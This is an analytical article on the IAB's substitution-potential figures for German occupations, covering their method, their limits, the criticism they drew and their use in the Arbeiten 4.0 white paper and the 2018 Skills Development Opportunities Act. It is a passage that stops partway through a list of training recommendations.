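# Britta Matthes's substitution-potential figures in the German policy debate on Arbeiten 4.0

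## What the figures measure and how they were first calculated

Substitution potential (*Substituierbarkeitspotenzial*) is the share of an occupation's core tasks that computers or computer-controlled machines could already do at a given date. Britta Matthes and Katharina Dengler, who now publishes as Katharina Grienberger, introduced the measure in 2015 at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg, the research arm of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Matthes headed the institute's research group on occupational labour markets, where Dengler was a researcher. In *Folgen der Digitalisierung für die Arbeitswelt* ("Consequences of digitalisation for the world of work", 2015), they calculated that 15 percent of employees in Germany worked in 2013 in occupations where computers could already do more than 70 percent of the tasks. The figure covers only jobs subject to social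 insurance contributions, which leaves out civil servants and the self-employed.

The result appeared during Arbeiten 4.0, a public dialogue on the future of work that the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs (the Labour Ministry) opened in April 2015. The ministry closed the dialogue in late 2016 with a white paper that drew on estimates of this kind. The IAB has since repeated the calculation for 2016, 2019 and 2022.

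### The 47 percent and its German versions

Dengler and Matthes were responding to an estimate for the United States that had attracted much attention in Germany. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US employees worked in occupations that computers were highly likely to be able to take over within 10 to 20 years. The Labour Ministry commissioned ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, to work out what this meant for Germany. Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015), in *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*, began by critically examining the Oxford method.

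Frey and Osborne had asked robotics experts at a workshop which occupations were automatable with current technology, and kept only the verdicts the experts felt sure of, which covered 70 of 702 occupations. They then used a statistical model to relate those verdicts to nine task characteristics representing things machines did badly, such as handling objects in unstructured surroundings, inventing something new, or persuading and caring for people. The model produced a probability for each of the other 632 occupations, and Frey and Osborne called anything above 70 percent high risk. Bonin and colleagues point out that this is strictly the probability that the experts would have called the occupation automatable, although Frey and Osborne wrote of jobs "at risk".

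The ZEW team applied the American automation probabilities to Germany in two ways. First they gave each German occupation the probabilities of its American counterparts, and found 42 percent of German employees in occupations with a probability above 70 percent. Then they dropped the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work, using PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which people in both countries report what they do in their own jobs. They estimated how the American probabilities varied with the reported tasks and applied that relationship to the German respondents. The share of jobs above the 70 percent threshold fell to 12 percent in Germany and 9 percent in the United States.

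Bonin and colleagues attribute the drop to the mixture of tasks in real jobs, because people in supposedly endangered occupations also negotiate and exchange information, which machines do badly. This is plausible, but the statistical method probably contributed too. The team found no clear link between people's tasks and the Oxford probabilities, and a model with weak predictors tends to bunch its estimates in the middle, so few of them exceed the 70 percent threshold. The 12 percent figure is therefore not simply a corrected version of the 42 percent figure.

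They also conceded that their second method still assumed that technology affects jobs in the same way in both countries, and that only a direct measurement for Germany could remove this assumption. Dengler and Matthes set out to make one. In December 2015, their short report *In kaum einem Beruf ist der Mensch vollständig ersetzbar* ("In hardly any occupation are people fully replaceable") cited the 42 percent, along with a 59 percent from the bank ING-DiBa, but not the 12 percent. They objected to borrowing American values because the two labour markets differ too much. Germany trains a large middle tier of skilled workers through apprenticeships and master craftsman courses, whereas most American high-school leavers take jobs that need no formal vocational training, and the same job title can cover different work. They added that technology experts usually overestimate what is coming,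 so one should establish what machines can do now before speculating about the future.

### From database entry to headcount

Dengler and Matthes calculated the figures from BERUFENET, the Federal Employment Agency's expert database of occupations, which careers advisers and job placement staff use every day. Occupational experts working for the agency use training regulations and job advertisements to record what each occupation requires, including tasks such as sorting products or giving advice. Dengler and Matthes used the 2013 version, in which a matrix linked about 8,000 requirements to about 3,900 occupations.

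The next step was to judge each of those requirements, using a scheme from an earlier method report. In that report, *Berufliche Tasks auf dem deutschen Arbeitsmarkt*, Dengler, Matthes and Paulus (2014) sorted the requirements into five types of task: three "non-routine" (analytical, interactive and manual) and two "routine" (cognitive and manual). They define a task as routine if a machine can carry it out by following programmable rules. Three people coded each requirement independently. Dengler (2019) explains in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen und Veränderbarkeit von Berufsbildern*, a statement to a Bundestag commission on vocational training, that the coders decided, yes or no, whether a computer-controlled machine or an algorithm could do the task fully automatically.

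The coders rated sorting products and calculating as replaceable by computers, but not managing and advising, which a computer can support without replacing anyone. They also rated tasks as irreplaceable if the technology existed but was not ready for regular use in Germany. Driving was one such task, because self-driving lorries were on the road in 2015 only for tests, on certain routes and with partial autonomy. Care work was another, despite the first care robots.

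For each occupation Dengler and Matthes then kept only the core requirements, those without which nobody can practise the occupation, and divided:

substitution potential = core tasks a machine could do ÷ all core tasks

Every core task has the same weight in this fraction. To get averages for larger groups of occupations, they weighted each occupation by its number of employees in 2012. For the headline figure, they instead sorted occupations into bands by substitution potential and counted the people working in each band.

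### The results for 2013 and the 70 percent line

| Band | Core tasks machines could do | Employees | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 30 percent | 11.79 million | 40 percent |
| Middle | over 30 to 70 percent | 13.19 million | 45 percent |
| High | over 70 percent | 4.41 million | 15 percent |

Within the low band, 2.4 million people worked in occupations where machines could do none of the core tasks, including bus drivers, teachers, hairdressers and geriatric nurses. Only about 130,000 people worked in the 20 occupations where machines could do all the core tasks, including proofreaders and the mechanics who sieve and sort hard coal. Dengler and Matthes did not expect even these occupations to disappear. They expected the coal mechanics, for example, to spend more of their time supervising and repairing the plant.

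The average substitution potential was almost the same for unskilled helpers (46.0 percent) as for skilled workers with at least two years of vocational training (45.4 percent). It was lower for specialists, such as master craftsmen, technicians and people with bachelor's degrees (33.4 percent), and lowest for experts with longer university courses (18.8 percent). Helpers often do manual work that is hard to turn into an algorithm, while some of what skilled workers do is easier to program. In the ZEW study, the probability of automation had fallen steadily with education, from 80 percent for people with primary schooling to 18 percent for those with doctorates. Those results gave reason to worry mainly about the low-skilled, but Dengler and Matthes concluded that skilled workers needed further training too. By type of work, manufacturing occupations had the highest average potential, at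 over 70 percent, and social and cultural services the lowest.

Dengler and Matthes call a substitution potential above 70 percent very high, citing Frey and Osborne for the threshold. In the Oxford study, however, 70 percent was a probability assigned to a whole occupation, while in the IAB's measure it is a proportion of tasks. The 12 percent and 15 percent figures are therefore not comparable, because the 12 percent is the share of jobs with a high modelled probability of becoming automatable in the future, and the 15 percent is the share of people working in occupations whose listed tasks were already mostly automatable.

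The 70 percent cutoff is arbitrary, and many people work in occupations close to it. Of the 4.41 million employees in the high band, 2.63 million were in occupations between 70 and 80 percent. Another 2.51 million were just below the band, between 60 and 70 percent. The headline figure would have been about 24 percent of employees with the cutoff at 60 percent, and about 6 percent with it at 80.

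In an invented example, an occupation has ten core tasks and 100,000 employees. Machines can do seven of the tasks, so the potential is 70 percent and all the employees are in the middle band. Then a new robot comes on the market, and the coders change one answer from no to yes. The potential rises to 80 percent and all 100,000 employees move into the high band, although only one of the ten judgements changed. If the database editors then add two core tasks that no machine can do, the potential drops to 8 out of 12, or 67 percent, and all 100,000 leave the high band again. An occupation that climbs from 10 to 60 percent, by contrast, has no effect on the headline share of employees in the high band. Any change in that share over time, including the later rise to about 25 percent for 2016 that Dengler reported, therefore depends heavily on which occupations were near the 70 percent threshold.

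### What the measure leaves out

Substitution potential measures only technical feasibility. Dengler and Matthes themselves listed what it leaves out. A machine that can do a task may cost more than the wages of the person doing it. There may be legal obstacles, such as the question of who is liable when a care robot causes an accident. People may also not want a robot looking after their children, or may object to the constant surveillance that automated care of the elderly could bring.

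The calculation also leaves out new work. People have to build, program and maintain the machines, and demand and employment may grow if automation lowers prices. Nor does the calculation estimate when a replaceable task will actually pass to a machine. The 15 percent figure is therefore not a forecast that 15 percent of jobs will disappear, as the authors stated explicitly. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn similarly argued in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit* that automation estimates often overstate the technical potential, and that firms are far from using all of it. Gregory and Zierahn had co-written the ZEW study.

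Dengler and Matthes went beyond their own caveats in one place, where they wrote that the results showed fears of massive job losses to be unfounded for the time being. A count of what machines could do in 2013 is no better evidence against future job losses than for them. Only the economic arguments about costs and new demand, which they took from other research, could support that reassurance.

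### Criticism of the coding

In *Operationalisierung von Ersetzungspotenzialen in Erwerbstätigkeiten durch Technologie*, Lewalder, Lukowski and colleagues (2019) at the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) write that Dengler and Matthes, like Frey and Osborne, judge tasks by technical possibility alone. They grant that this gives an index anyone can read, but they follow the view that it misses how often people do a task and in what setting. They take an example from the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer, who describes a fitter whose work follows a strict protocol and looks like routine. The fitter increasingly has to anticipate and solve problems in unpredictable surroundings, so a machine that can perform each listed step would still not be a replacement.

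Under the yes-or-no coding, a core task that fills half the week counts the same as one that comes up twice a year. The coding can also make the substitution potential too low or too high. A task gets a no even if a machine can do nine tenths of it, which lowers the potential, while a fitter's steps may each get a yes when judged one at a time, which raises it.

Lewalder and colleagues also had doubts about BERUFENET, though they call it probably the most comprehensive source on occupations in Germany. Its editors filter what firms report for the purposes of job placement. Entries may omit skills that everyone takes for granted, as job advertisements do, and tasks found so far in only a few advanced firms are added late. This delay is a problem for a measure of digital change because the missing tasks are the newest ones.

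Dengler and colleagues took their definition of "routine" from the American economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, for whom a task is routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They reason that such tasks can be programmed because they repeat a fixed procedure, but repetition alone does not make a task routine. On this definition, bookkeeping is routine but driving a lorry is not, even if the driver finds it monotonous. The claim that machines can replace routine tasks is therefore true by definition, and the figures depend on the coders' knowledge of what machines can do. The reference to explicit rules is also dated, since Dengler counted self-learning programs, whose rules nobody writes out in advance, among the technologies that became ready for the market between 2013 and 2016.

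The BIBB team instead built an index from a survey of 20,000 workers. It contrasts answers to two questions, on how often the work is prescribed in every detail and how often the same operation repeats, with answers to questions on teaching, repairing and trying out new methods. The index captures frequency, which the IAB's measure cannot. One of its problems is that in the 2018 data the repair question fell below the statistical threshold Lewalder and colleagues give for including an item. They kept it so that they could compare years.

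Dengler and Matthes are not known to have replied directly to the BIBB paper, but they had defended their choice five years before it appeared. Dengler and colleagues argued that people are rather bad at judging whether a computer could do their job, as Matthes had found when she helped design such questions for another German survey. They also noted that the BIBB survey was never meant to measure tasks and that its population and questionnaire had changed over the years. They did not reject surveys, but wrote that a survey describes the individual workplace, while an expert database describes what an occupation usually requires.

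That is a fair defence of using the database, but not of the headcount. The IAB gives every employee in an occupation the same value, although the ZEW team had found that people in the same occupation often do quite different work. The 4.41 million are people in occupations with a high potential, and some of them will have had jobs with few tasks that machines could do.

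## The Arbeiten 4.0 dialogue and the 2016 white paper

When the Labour Ministry opened the Arbeiten 4.0 dialogue in April 2015, it could not use substitution potentials, because Dengler and Matthes did not publish them until late that year. It did have the ZEW team's 12 percent figure, as the team delivered its final report that same month. The dialogue began with a green paper, a government document that raises questions for discussion, and the ministry committed early on to a white paper with first answers.

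The white paper, *Arbeiten 4.0*, includes the Labour Ministry's (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales) own account of the process. The ministry thought the German debate about "Industrie 4.0", the networking of machines and factories, had concentrated on technology and largely ignored work. Labour Minister Andrea Nahles therefore asked how Germany could preserve or even strengthen "good work", which includes fair pay, social security and a say in how the work is organised. The ministry also wanted to know whether digitalisation would destroy more jobs than it created, whose jobs would go, and where new ones would appear. Substitution potential can help answer only the question of whose jobs might be affected.

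More than 50 associations, public bodies, companies and individuals submitted statements on the green paper, and the ministry discussed them at a halfway conference on 15 March 2016. It also held seven workshops with over 200 experts, commissioned more than twenty pieces of research, and showed seven documentary films about work around the country, drawing over 8,000 people. It presented a draft of the white paper at the closing conference on 29 November 2016 and issued the final edition in March 2017.

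### What the IAB told the Bundestag

Matthes and Dengler first submitted their work to parliament while the dialogue was under way. On 30 September 2015 the Bundestag's Digital Agenda committee held an expert session on digital work, and the IAB and the Federal Employment Agency provided written answers to a list of questions for it. Matthes co-wrote two of the answers. The longer one (Dengler, Lehmer and colleagues 2015, in *Fragenkatalog zum Fachgespräch zum Thema „Digitale Arbeit“*) responded to a question about how many jobs digitalisation would create and destroy.

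In its question, the committee credited Frey and Osborne with an estimate of 18 million jobs lost worldwide. Their study covered only the United States, and the number probably came from ING-DiBa's estimate of 59 percent for Germany, which is about 18 million of the country's 31 million employees in jobs subject to social insurance. The IAB team did not comment on the 18 million. They gave the American result as 47 percent of employees and then previewed the study that Dengler and Matthes were about to publish.

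The preview explained the calculation but left out the 15 percent. Its main message was that the fear that a whole occupation might vanish is rarely justified, because almost every occupation includes tasks that computers cannot yet take over. The team expected existing occupations to change and new ones to emerge. They also pointed out that firms can automate only if they find enough workers skilled in the new technology, so a shortage of such workers could slow automation.

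In this answer the researchers still called their measure "substitution risks" (*Substituierbarkeitsrisiken*), and they used the same word for Frey and Osborne's probabilities. In the published study, Dengler and Matthes wrote of substitution potential instead. The later term is better because the measure is a share of tasks, not the chance that something bad will happen. The researchers also went a little further than the measure allows when they wrote in the September answer that the share indicates how strongly an occupation will "most probably" change in the next few years.

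For the number of jobs, the IAB team turned to a separate piece of research, the Industry 4.0 scenario, which the IAB had worked out with BIBB and GWS, an economic modelling institute. The modellers assumed that German industry would digitalise quickly, and added the consequences one at a time:

1. firms invest more in equipment;
2. companies build the networks for fast internet;
3. firms' staff and material costs change;
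4. firms need different occupations and qualifications;
5. demand for goods possibly rises.

In 2030 there would be 60,000 fewer jobs than in a reference scenario without this push. The difference is small because the 490,000 jobs lost, mainly in manufacturing, would be nearly offset by 430,000 new ones elsewhere.

The team stressed that the assumptions were favourable to Germany. If firms digitalised late or half-heartedly, Germany would export less and import more of the new goods. The scenario depends heavily on such assumptions, but unlike the substitution potentials, it can at least address the committee's question.

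Matthes's other answer, with Florian Lehmer and Enzo Weber, was about a proposed legal right to work at flexible times and places. They replied that nobody could yet say with enough certainty what such a right would do. Parents, carers and older people might benefit, but employers' demands might extend into private life. They added that people need to be able to work independently to benefit from flexible work, and that schools and in-company training should do more to prepare them. This recommendation was unrelated to the share of tasks that machines could do.

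The 15 percent figure had reached parliament by March 2016. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) reprinted Dengler and Matthes's summary of their study, including the figure's definition and the year it referred to, in *Industrie 4.0 und Arbeitsmarktprognosen bis 2030* (2016). It finished this overview on 15 March, the day of the ministry's halfway conference. The service writes such overviews for individual members of parliament, so it is unclear how many of them read this one.

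### The 12 and the 15 percent in the white paper

In the white paper's chapter on jobs, the Labour Ministry gave the ZEW estimate more prominence. It dismissed Frey and Osborne's 47 percent and the corresponding 42 percent for Germany, arguing that these figures hold only if firms automate everything they theoretically could and machines can do every task in the occupations concerned. The ZEW estimate, which allows for machines taking over single tasks, put about 12 percent of German employees in jobs at high risk of automation. The ministry added that even this was only a "potential", because automation faces legal, social and economic limits, and that over three percent of employees change occupation every year anyway.

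The 15 percent figure appears seven pages later, in a box on further studies. There the ministry reports a survey in which 13 percent of employees feared that a machine would take over their own job within ten years, and says this matches the 12 percent. It then mentions "another analysis of the tasks", which puts 15 percent of employees at high risk "in this respect". The ministry names Dengler and Matthes in a footnote rather than in the text, and it also cites the ZEW study for the 12 percent in a footnote. In the text of the same box, however, it names the IAB as a source of the Industry 4.0 scenario. Readers who skipped the footnote would not have learned that the 15 percent also came from the IAB.

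The wording is also wrong. The preceding sentence is about the ZEW team's probabilities of automation, so "in this respect" presents the 15 percent as a second estimate of the same thing, which it is not. The ministry used "potential" for the ZEW probability and "risks" for the IAB potential, perhaps to vary its terms. The IAB researchers had used "risks" in September 2015, but they had dropped it from the title and summary of the study that the ministry cites.

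The ministry warned that the figures do not measure exactly the same thing and that their similarity might be a coincidence. It still concluded that they indicate an order of magnitude, "about a seventh to an eighth" of employees, which it called significant but far from 47 percent.

This conclusion does not follow. If the similarity may be a coincidence, the 15 percent does not corroborate the 12 percent, and a survey of people's fears cannot corroborate either figure. The 15 percent also depends heavily on the cutoff. Its contrast with the 47 percent does not mean very much, because the 15 percent is about 2013 and the 47 percent is about the future. The box does support the more modest point that researchers who looked at tasks in Germany had arrived at much lower numbers than the 47 percent in the headlines.

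### The forecasts

The Labour Ministry relied far more on its own labour-market forecast to 2030 than on either percentage. In 2011 it had commissioned the Munich research firm Economix to produce such forecasts regularly. The Bundestag's research service noted that the first report dealt mainly with the ageing population and the second with immigration, and that neither took account of digitalisation. The third report, by Kurt Vogler-Ludwig and colleagues in 2016, was the first to include it.

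They compared two scenarios. In the basic one, digitalisation continues slowly but steadily, and about as many people have work in 2030 as in 2014. In the other, Germany becomes a technological pioneer, and the government gears education and infrastructure to digital change. This faster digitalisation eliminates a further 750,000 jobs in 27 industries, among them retail, printing and public administration, and adds one million in 13 others, such as IT services and research. On balance, about 250,000 more people are in work.

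| Forecast for 2030 | Jobs lost | Jobs gained | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry 4.0 scenario, against its reference scenario | 490,000 | 430,000 | minus 60,000 |
| Ministry's forecast, fast against slow digitalisation | 750,000 | 1,000,000 | plus 250,000 |

The two forecasts differ on whether the net effect is positive, but both effects are small in a country with over 40 million people in work. In both forecasts, the number of jobs moving between industries is far larger than the net change, which was the more useful result for a ministry thinking about retraining. The fast scenario combines new technology with better education and infrastructure policy, so its gain of a quarter of a million jobs is partly the effect of policies that the ministry was recommending.

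The ministry also cited other forecasts in the box, including the Industry 4.0 scenario and a Boston Consulting Group estimate of 350,000 additional jobs by 2025. In the chapter itself, it cautioned that forecasts offer only some orientation and no certainty. In the summary at the front of the white paper, it left out this caution and stated flatly that there would be no mass automation of jobs.

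Next to the passage where the ministry moves from the percentages to the forecast, it printed an objection from the VDMA, the association of German machinery and plant makers. In its statement on the green paper, the VDMA had argued that machines can take over only tasks, not whole occupations. It added that analyses of tasks leave out new jobs and the way firms and their staff adapt, so one cannot infer effects on the whole economy from them. The objection is correct, although the VDMA's members build the machines in question and had an interest in calming people down. It applies to both the 12 percent and the 15 percent, and Dengler and Matthes make much the same point in their own list of caveats.

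Dengler repeated the reassuring conclusion from 2015 in a short paper for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Nahles's Social Democratic Party. In the English edition, *The impacts of digitalisation on the working environment* (2016), Dengler wrote at the outset that the findings show fears of massive job losses to be unfounded. According to the IAB's summary of the German edition, the fears were unfounded "at present". Without that qualifier, a statement about the technology of 2013 becomes a general reassurance.

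### The footnote on polarisation

The ministry cited Dengler and Matthes a second time in the chapter on jobs, this time for the claim that there was so far no evidence of polarisation in Germany, nor of a slump in mid-skilled employment. It cited their study alongside two studies of wages from 2009 and 2010. Polarisation means that jobs in the middle of the skill range disappear while jobs at the top and the bottom increase. This could happen if computers mainly replace routine office and factory work, which in Germany people with vocational training often do. Wages could then polarise in the same way.

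The substitution potentials cannot show whether mid-skilled jobs have disappeared. They measure what machines could do in a single year, 2013, and include neither wages nor changes in employment. Answering that question requires tracking the number of people in those jobs over time.

The study has some bearing on whether polarisation is likely in future. Dengler noted in the foundation paper that substitution potential was hardly lower for skilled workers than for helpers and fell only above that level, although one would expect it to fall as the demands of an occupation rise. If firms replaced people in proportion to these potentials, the middle would not shrink faster than the bottom. Both would shrink relative to the top, which is a different form of inequality from the one the ministry was discussing.

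So the footnote supports the claim only indirectly. It introduces its references with *vgl.* ("compare"), which allows for a loose connection, but the claim is about evidence from the past. The two wage studies are the right kind of evidence, though they came out five and six years before the dialogue began. Elsewhere in the chapter, the ministry cited a 2016 study by the labour economist Werner Eichhorst and colleagues for more recent signs that mid-skilled routine work was becoming less important, so "no evidence" is somewhat too strong even by the ministry's own account.

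### Employment insurance and the right to training

The white paper's main proposals on training are in a later chapter on employability. The ministry wanted to turn unemployment insurance step by step into an "employment insurance" (*Arbeitsversicherung*). The existing insurance mostly steps in when people lose their jobs or are about to. The new one would also support them earlier, with advice and training, so that they could keep their jobs or move to better ones. The plan had several stages:

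- The Federal Employment Agency would offer careers advice to everyone, including people in work, and people would have a right to independent advice on careers and training.
- It would pay for more training for employees, including those who already have a vocational qualification.
- In the longer term, people would have a right to continuing education.
- The federal government, the states, employers and unions would work out a common strategy at a national conference on continuing education.

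The ministry does not base any of this on the 15 percent figure, which does not appear in the chapter. It does not use the 12 percent figure or cite Dengler and Matthes there either. It begins by conceding that the forecasts differ, but argues that they all predict great change in occupations and industries in the coming decades, a premise that would have held whether the figure was 5 percent or 40 percent.

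The ministry drew its specific arguments from other sources. According to the official statistics it cited, more than half of adults took part in training in 2014, but older people, the low-skilled, temporary workers and employees of small firms did so much less often. It also cited the OECD's survey of adult skills, which found that only eight percent of respondents never use a computer at work. The Federal Employment Agency had tested careers advice for people in work in a pilot project and judged it a success, and the chapter mentions an IAB evaluation of that pilot. The ministry drew on the political scientist Günther Schmid for the idea of an employment insurance, on which he had published an article in 2012. It also recalled that a debate about automation in the 1960s had led to the Employment Promotion Act of 1969, the basis of Germany's preventive labour-market policy.

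One argument in the chapter resembles a conclusion that Dengler and Matthes drew from the similar substitution potentials of helpers and skilled workers. The ministry writes that when technology changes quickly, people with a vocational qualification also struggle to keep up without further training, and that support must not be confined to the low-skilled. But it gives no source for the argument, which was common in 2016. Companies and employers' associations had said in their statements that all employees would need to keep learning. In the chapter on jobs, where the ministry calls for better qualifications "at all levels", it cites its own forecast and the ZEW researchers.

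The ministry cross-references the two chapters, so the 15 percent figure is part of the general background to the training proposals, though the proposals would look the same without it.

The IAB was well represented in the dialogue and may have had influence that the citations don't show. Its director, Joachim Möller, and its deputy director, Ulrich Walwei, sat on the ministry's 18-member advisory group. Walwei also spoke on working hours at one workshop. Holger Bonin, the lead author of the ZEW study, was the speaker on jobs and occupations at the workshop on digitalisation and employment. The ministry's lists of advisers and workshop speakers include neither Matthes nor Dengler. Matthes has a second entry in the bibliography, a 2016 IAB report on how far German firms had digitalised, which she wrote with Lehmer and three ZEW researchers. Möller and Walwei may well have brought up the substitution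 potentials in the advisory group, and Matthes may have been among the 200 or so workshop participants, since the lists name only the speakers. No published document of the dialogue confirms either.

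## The rise to 25 percent and continuing-education policy from 2018

In the white paper, the Labour Ministry had argued for more training without using the IAB's figures, but in October 2018 the federal government used them in a bill on training for people in work. By then, Dengler and Matthes (2018) had repeated their calculation for the technology of 2016 in *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale von Berufen*. They found that 25 percent of employees were in occupations with a high substitution potential, up from 15 percent in 2013.

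| Band | Employees 2013 | Share 2013 | Employees 2016 | Share 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.8 million | 40 percent | 9.0 million | 28 percent |
| Middle | 13.2 million | 45 percent | 14.6 million | 46 percent |
| High | 4.4 million | 15 percent | 7.9 million | 25 percent |

The average potentials rose by roughly a fifth to a quarter, from 46 to 58 percent for helpers, from 45 to 54 for skilled workers, from 33 to 40 for specialists and from 19 to 24 for experts. The headline share of employees in the high band grew much more steeply, by two thirds, partly because many had been in occupations just below the 70 percent threshold.

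### Why the share rose

Dengler explained the increase in March 2019 in the talk to the Bundestag's commission on vocational training. Four technologies had become ready for the market between 2013 and 2016:

- mobile robots that work alongside people, for example picking goods in a warehouse or loading machines;
- self-learning programs, which can check insurance applications and tax returns;
- the first uses of 3D printing, such as making models and dentures;
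- virtual reality, which can show an inexperienced fitter the next step.

The coders therefore changed many answers from no to yes. The potential rose most in transport and logistics occupations, by 20 percentage points to 56 percent, because robots could now handle nearly all the movement of materials along a production line. The coders still rated driving a lorry or a bus as irreplaceable. In business services such as accounting and tax advice, the potential rose by 19 points to 60 percent, mainly because of software that applies legal rules. Manufacturing occupations still had the highest potential, at 83 percent.

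New technology raises the potential only if occupations stay much the same. When a machine takes over a task, it may drop out of the occupation's profile, and the occupation may gain new tasks that machines cannot do. Dengler reported that "calculating", for example, appeared in fewer profiles in 2016 than in 2013. Most of the new tasks involved digital technology directly, such as using simulation software. In most occupations, however, these changes were too slow to offset the new technology.

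The exceptions were IT and natural science occupations and health occupations, where the potential fell slightly. In IT, replaceable tasks had become less important and jobs had gained many irreplaceable ones. Scientific staff spent less time operating equipment and more analysing data. In health, 3D printing made some tasks in medical technology replaceable, but administrative work had shrunk as a share of nursing, and on balance the potential fell by one percentage point.

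A high potential is thus partly a sign that people are still doing work that machines could do. If firms automated all of that work and the occupational profiles no longer listed it, the potential would fall to zero. The figure is therefore a reasonable indicator of how much an occupation may still have to adapt, but a poor measure of how much automation has already happened.

The "profiles" in this explanation are entries in BERUFENET, and the BIBB researchers had warned that its editors are late to add tasks found only in a few advanced firms. An occupation that had changed in practice but not yet in the database would look the same as one that had failed to keep pace, so some of the rise to 25 percent may be due to slow editing.

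### The Skills Development Opportunities Act

The government submitted its bill for the Skills Development Opportunities Act (Qualifizierungschancengesetz) to the Bundestag on 12 October 2018, with the Labour Ministry in charge. The act came into force on 1 January 2019. Its main change to training was to rewrite section 82 of Social Code III, the law on employment promotion. Until then the Federal Employment Agency could pay to train employees only if they had no vocational qualification, were threatened with unemployment or worked in small and medium-sized firms. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Chancen für Qualifizierung* (2018) opened this support to all employees, regardless of age, qualification or firm size.

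The government attached several conditions in the bill. The course had to last more than four weeks, take place outside the firm and teach skills beyond those needed for a quick adjustment to the current job. At least four years had to have passed since the employee's vocational qualification and since any earlier publicly funded training. Employers with 250 or more staff had to pay at least 75 percent of the course fees and those with 10 to 249 at least half. Firms with fewer than 10 were normally exempt.

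Section 82 also tied the support loosely to automation, with replaceable tasks as one of three grounds for receiving it. The support "should" (*soll*) be aimed at employees whose tasks technology can replace, or whom structural change affects in some other way, so that they can adapt their skills. Employees who wanted to train for an occupation with a shortage of workers were also eligible.

Firms with fewer than 250 staff were exempt from the condition until the end of 2020. After that, they were exempt only for employees who were at least 45 or severely disabled. According to the government, just under 40 percent of employees worked in large companies, so the condition at first affected a minority of the workforce.

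Taken literally, the substitution condition in section 82 would have excluded few of the employees it applied to. Dengler and Matthes calculated that about 92 percent of employees in 2013 worked in occupations with at least one replaceable core task. The government presumably had a stricter test in mind, since its explanatory memorandum referred to people affected by a "high" substitution potential, but it included neither the 70 percent threshold nor any other in section 82. For shortage occupations, by contrast, it pointed to the Federal Employment Agency's six-monthly analysis.

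### How the government used the figures

In the explanatory memorandum, the government cited the rise from 15 to 25 percent, named the IAB's 2018 report as the source and explained what a high potential means. It listed the increases by type of occupation and by skill level, and concluded that technological change affects all employees, but especially those in industrial and technical occupations and business services. It referred to the increase again in the reasons for section 82.

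The most specific use of the figures concerns section 81, on training for the unemployed. Under the old rules, unemployed people who already had a vocational qualification could get support only if they needed the training to find work again. The Bundesregierung now wanted to fund broader training for them as well. It cited the substitution potential of 54 percent in skilled occupations, only four percentage points below that of helpers, and an IAB finding that digitalisation changes what employers require of their staff. Dengler and Matthes had drawn the same conclusion in 2015. In the white paper, the ministry had tied the figures much less closely to any particular provision.

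On the first page of the bill, the government wrote that qualifications increasingly decide people's chances when occupations change more slowly than the potential uses of new technologies. It borrowed this comparison from the IAB without naming the institute. Dengler and Matthes had ended the summary of their 2018 report with almost the same one.

The memorandum is wrong, or at least confusing, about regional differences. Directly after the 25 percent for 2016, the government wrote that the share varies between 8 percent in Berlin and more than 20 percent in Saarland, but those figures are for 2013. For 2016 they were almost 15 and about 30 percent. The government could hardly have known this when it drafted the text, because the bill went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, on 20 September, and the IAB didn't publish the new regional results until 2 October.

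The government expected substitution potentials to keep growing and firms to make more use of them, but gave no source. Continued growth is a plausible extrapolation from the IAB's results. Greater use is not, because the measure does not cover whether firms will use the potential, and the government did not mention the obstacles to use when it cited the figures. Without the assumption of greater use, the rise to 25 percent is weak evidence of how soon people will need new skills.

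It is harder to say whether the figures changed the law. The main idea predates the 25 percent figure, since the ministry had already proposed in the white paper to fund training for employees with vocational qualifications. In the memorandum, the government also cited the coalition agreement, which called for wider access to training, and recommendations from the OECD and the EU. The scale of the programme does not follow from the figures either. The government expected about 73,000 applications a year, less than one percent of the 7.9 million people in the high band. The IAB's work may well have influenced the wording of section 82, because "tasks that technology can replace" is close to a definition of substitution potential and the government used the IAB's results to explain the sentence. But the government does not say in the memorandum where the wording came from.

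The bill also links the figures indirectly to the National Skills Strategy. The government described the planned training support as a contribution to developing such a strategy with the states and associations. The partners agreed on the strategy in June 2019, half a year after the act came into force, and updated it in 2022. The ministry had proposed a common strategy in the white paper, so this plan too predated the 25 percent figure.

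### What the study commission heard

In June 2018 the Bundestag set up a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) on vocational education in the digital world of work. In such commissions, members of parliament and outside experts prepare recommendations together. Matthes appeared at a public hearing on 11 February 2019, after the act had come into force, and Dengler spoke on substitution potentials to one of the commission's project groups a month later.

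In *Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt*, a written response to the commission's questions, Matthes, Dauth and colleagues (2019) found no sign that technological progress had reduced employment overall. Since 1993, some firms had cut an average of 9 to 10 of every 100 jobs each year, while others had added about as many. The team also cited a study, which Dauth had co-written, of industrial robots in Germany from 1994 to 2014. Each additional robot had eliminated about two jobs in manufacturing, but about two had appeared in services. Workers already in manufacturing had mostly kept their jobs, and the decline came from fewer young people starting there. However, wages fell for some of these workers, in the production occupations most exposed to robots.

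The team said the substitution potentials indicate which occupations, industries and regions technology might affect, and where people might need further training or retraining. They repeated the caveats from 2015 and warned against reading the potentials as a forecast of job losses. They added that customers may prefer handmade goods, such as bread from a craft baker.

They did, however, report a first test of whether the potentials are related to employment. Between 2013 and 2016, employment grew about 0.75 percentage points less for every additional 10 points of substitution potential, after controlling for age, sex, qualifications, region, industry and other characteristics. Employment in an occupation with a potential of 80 percent would thus have grown about 4.5 points less than in one with 20 percent.

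This is a correlation over three years, and something other than automation may explain part of it. There were clear exceptions, such as transport and logistics, where employment grew strongly despite high substitution potential. Still, the correlation is better evidence than the 25 percent figure that the measure identifies occupations where people may have to adapt. It does not suggest that employment in those occupations necessarily fell.

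Matthes and her co-authors recommended several changes to training:

- Reduce the number of apprenticeship occupations by merging related ones, with a common core and later specialisation.
- Turn vocational schools, training centres shared by several firms and technology centres into the main places for learning about digital technology.
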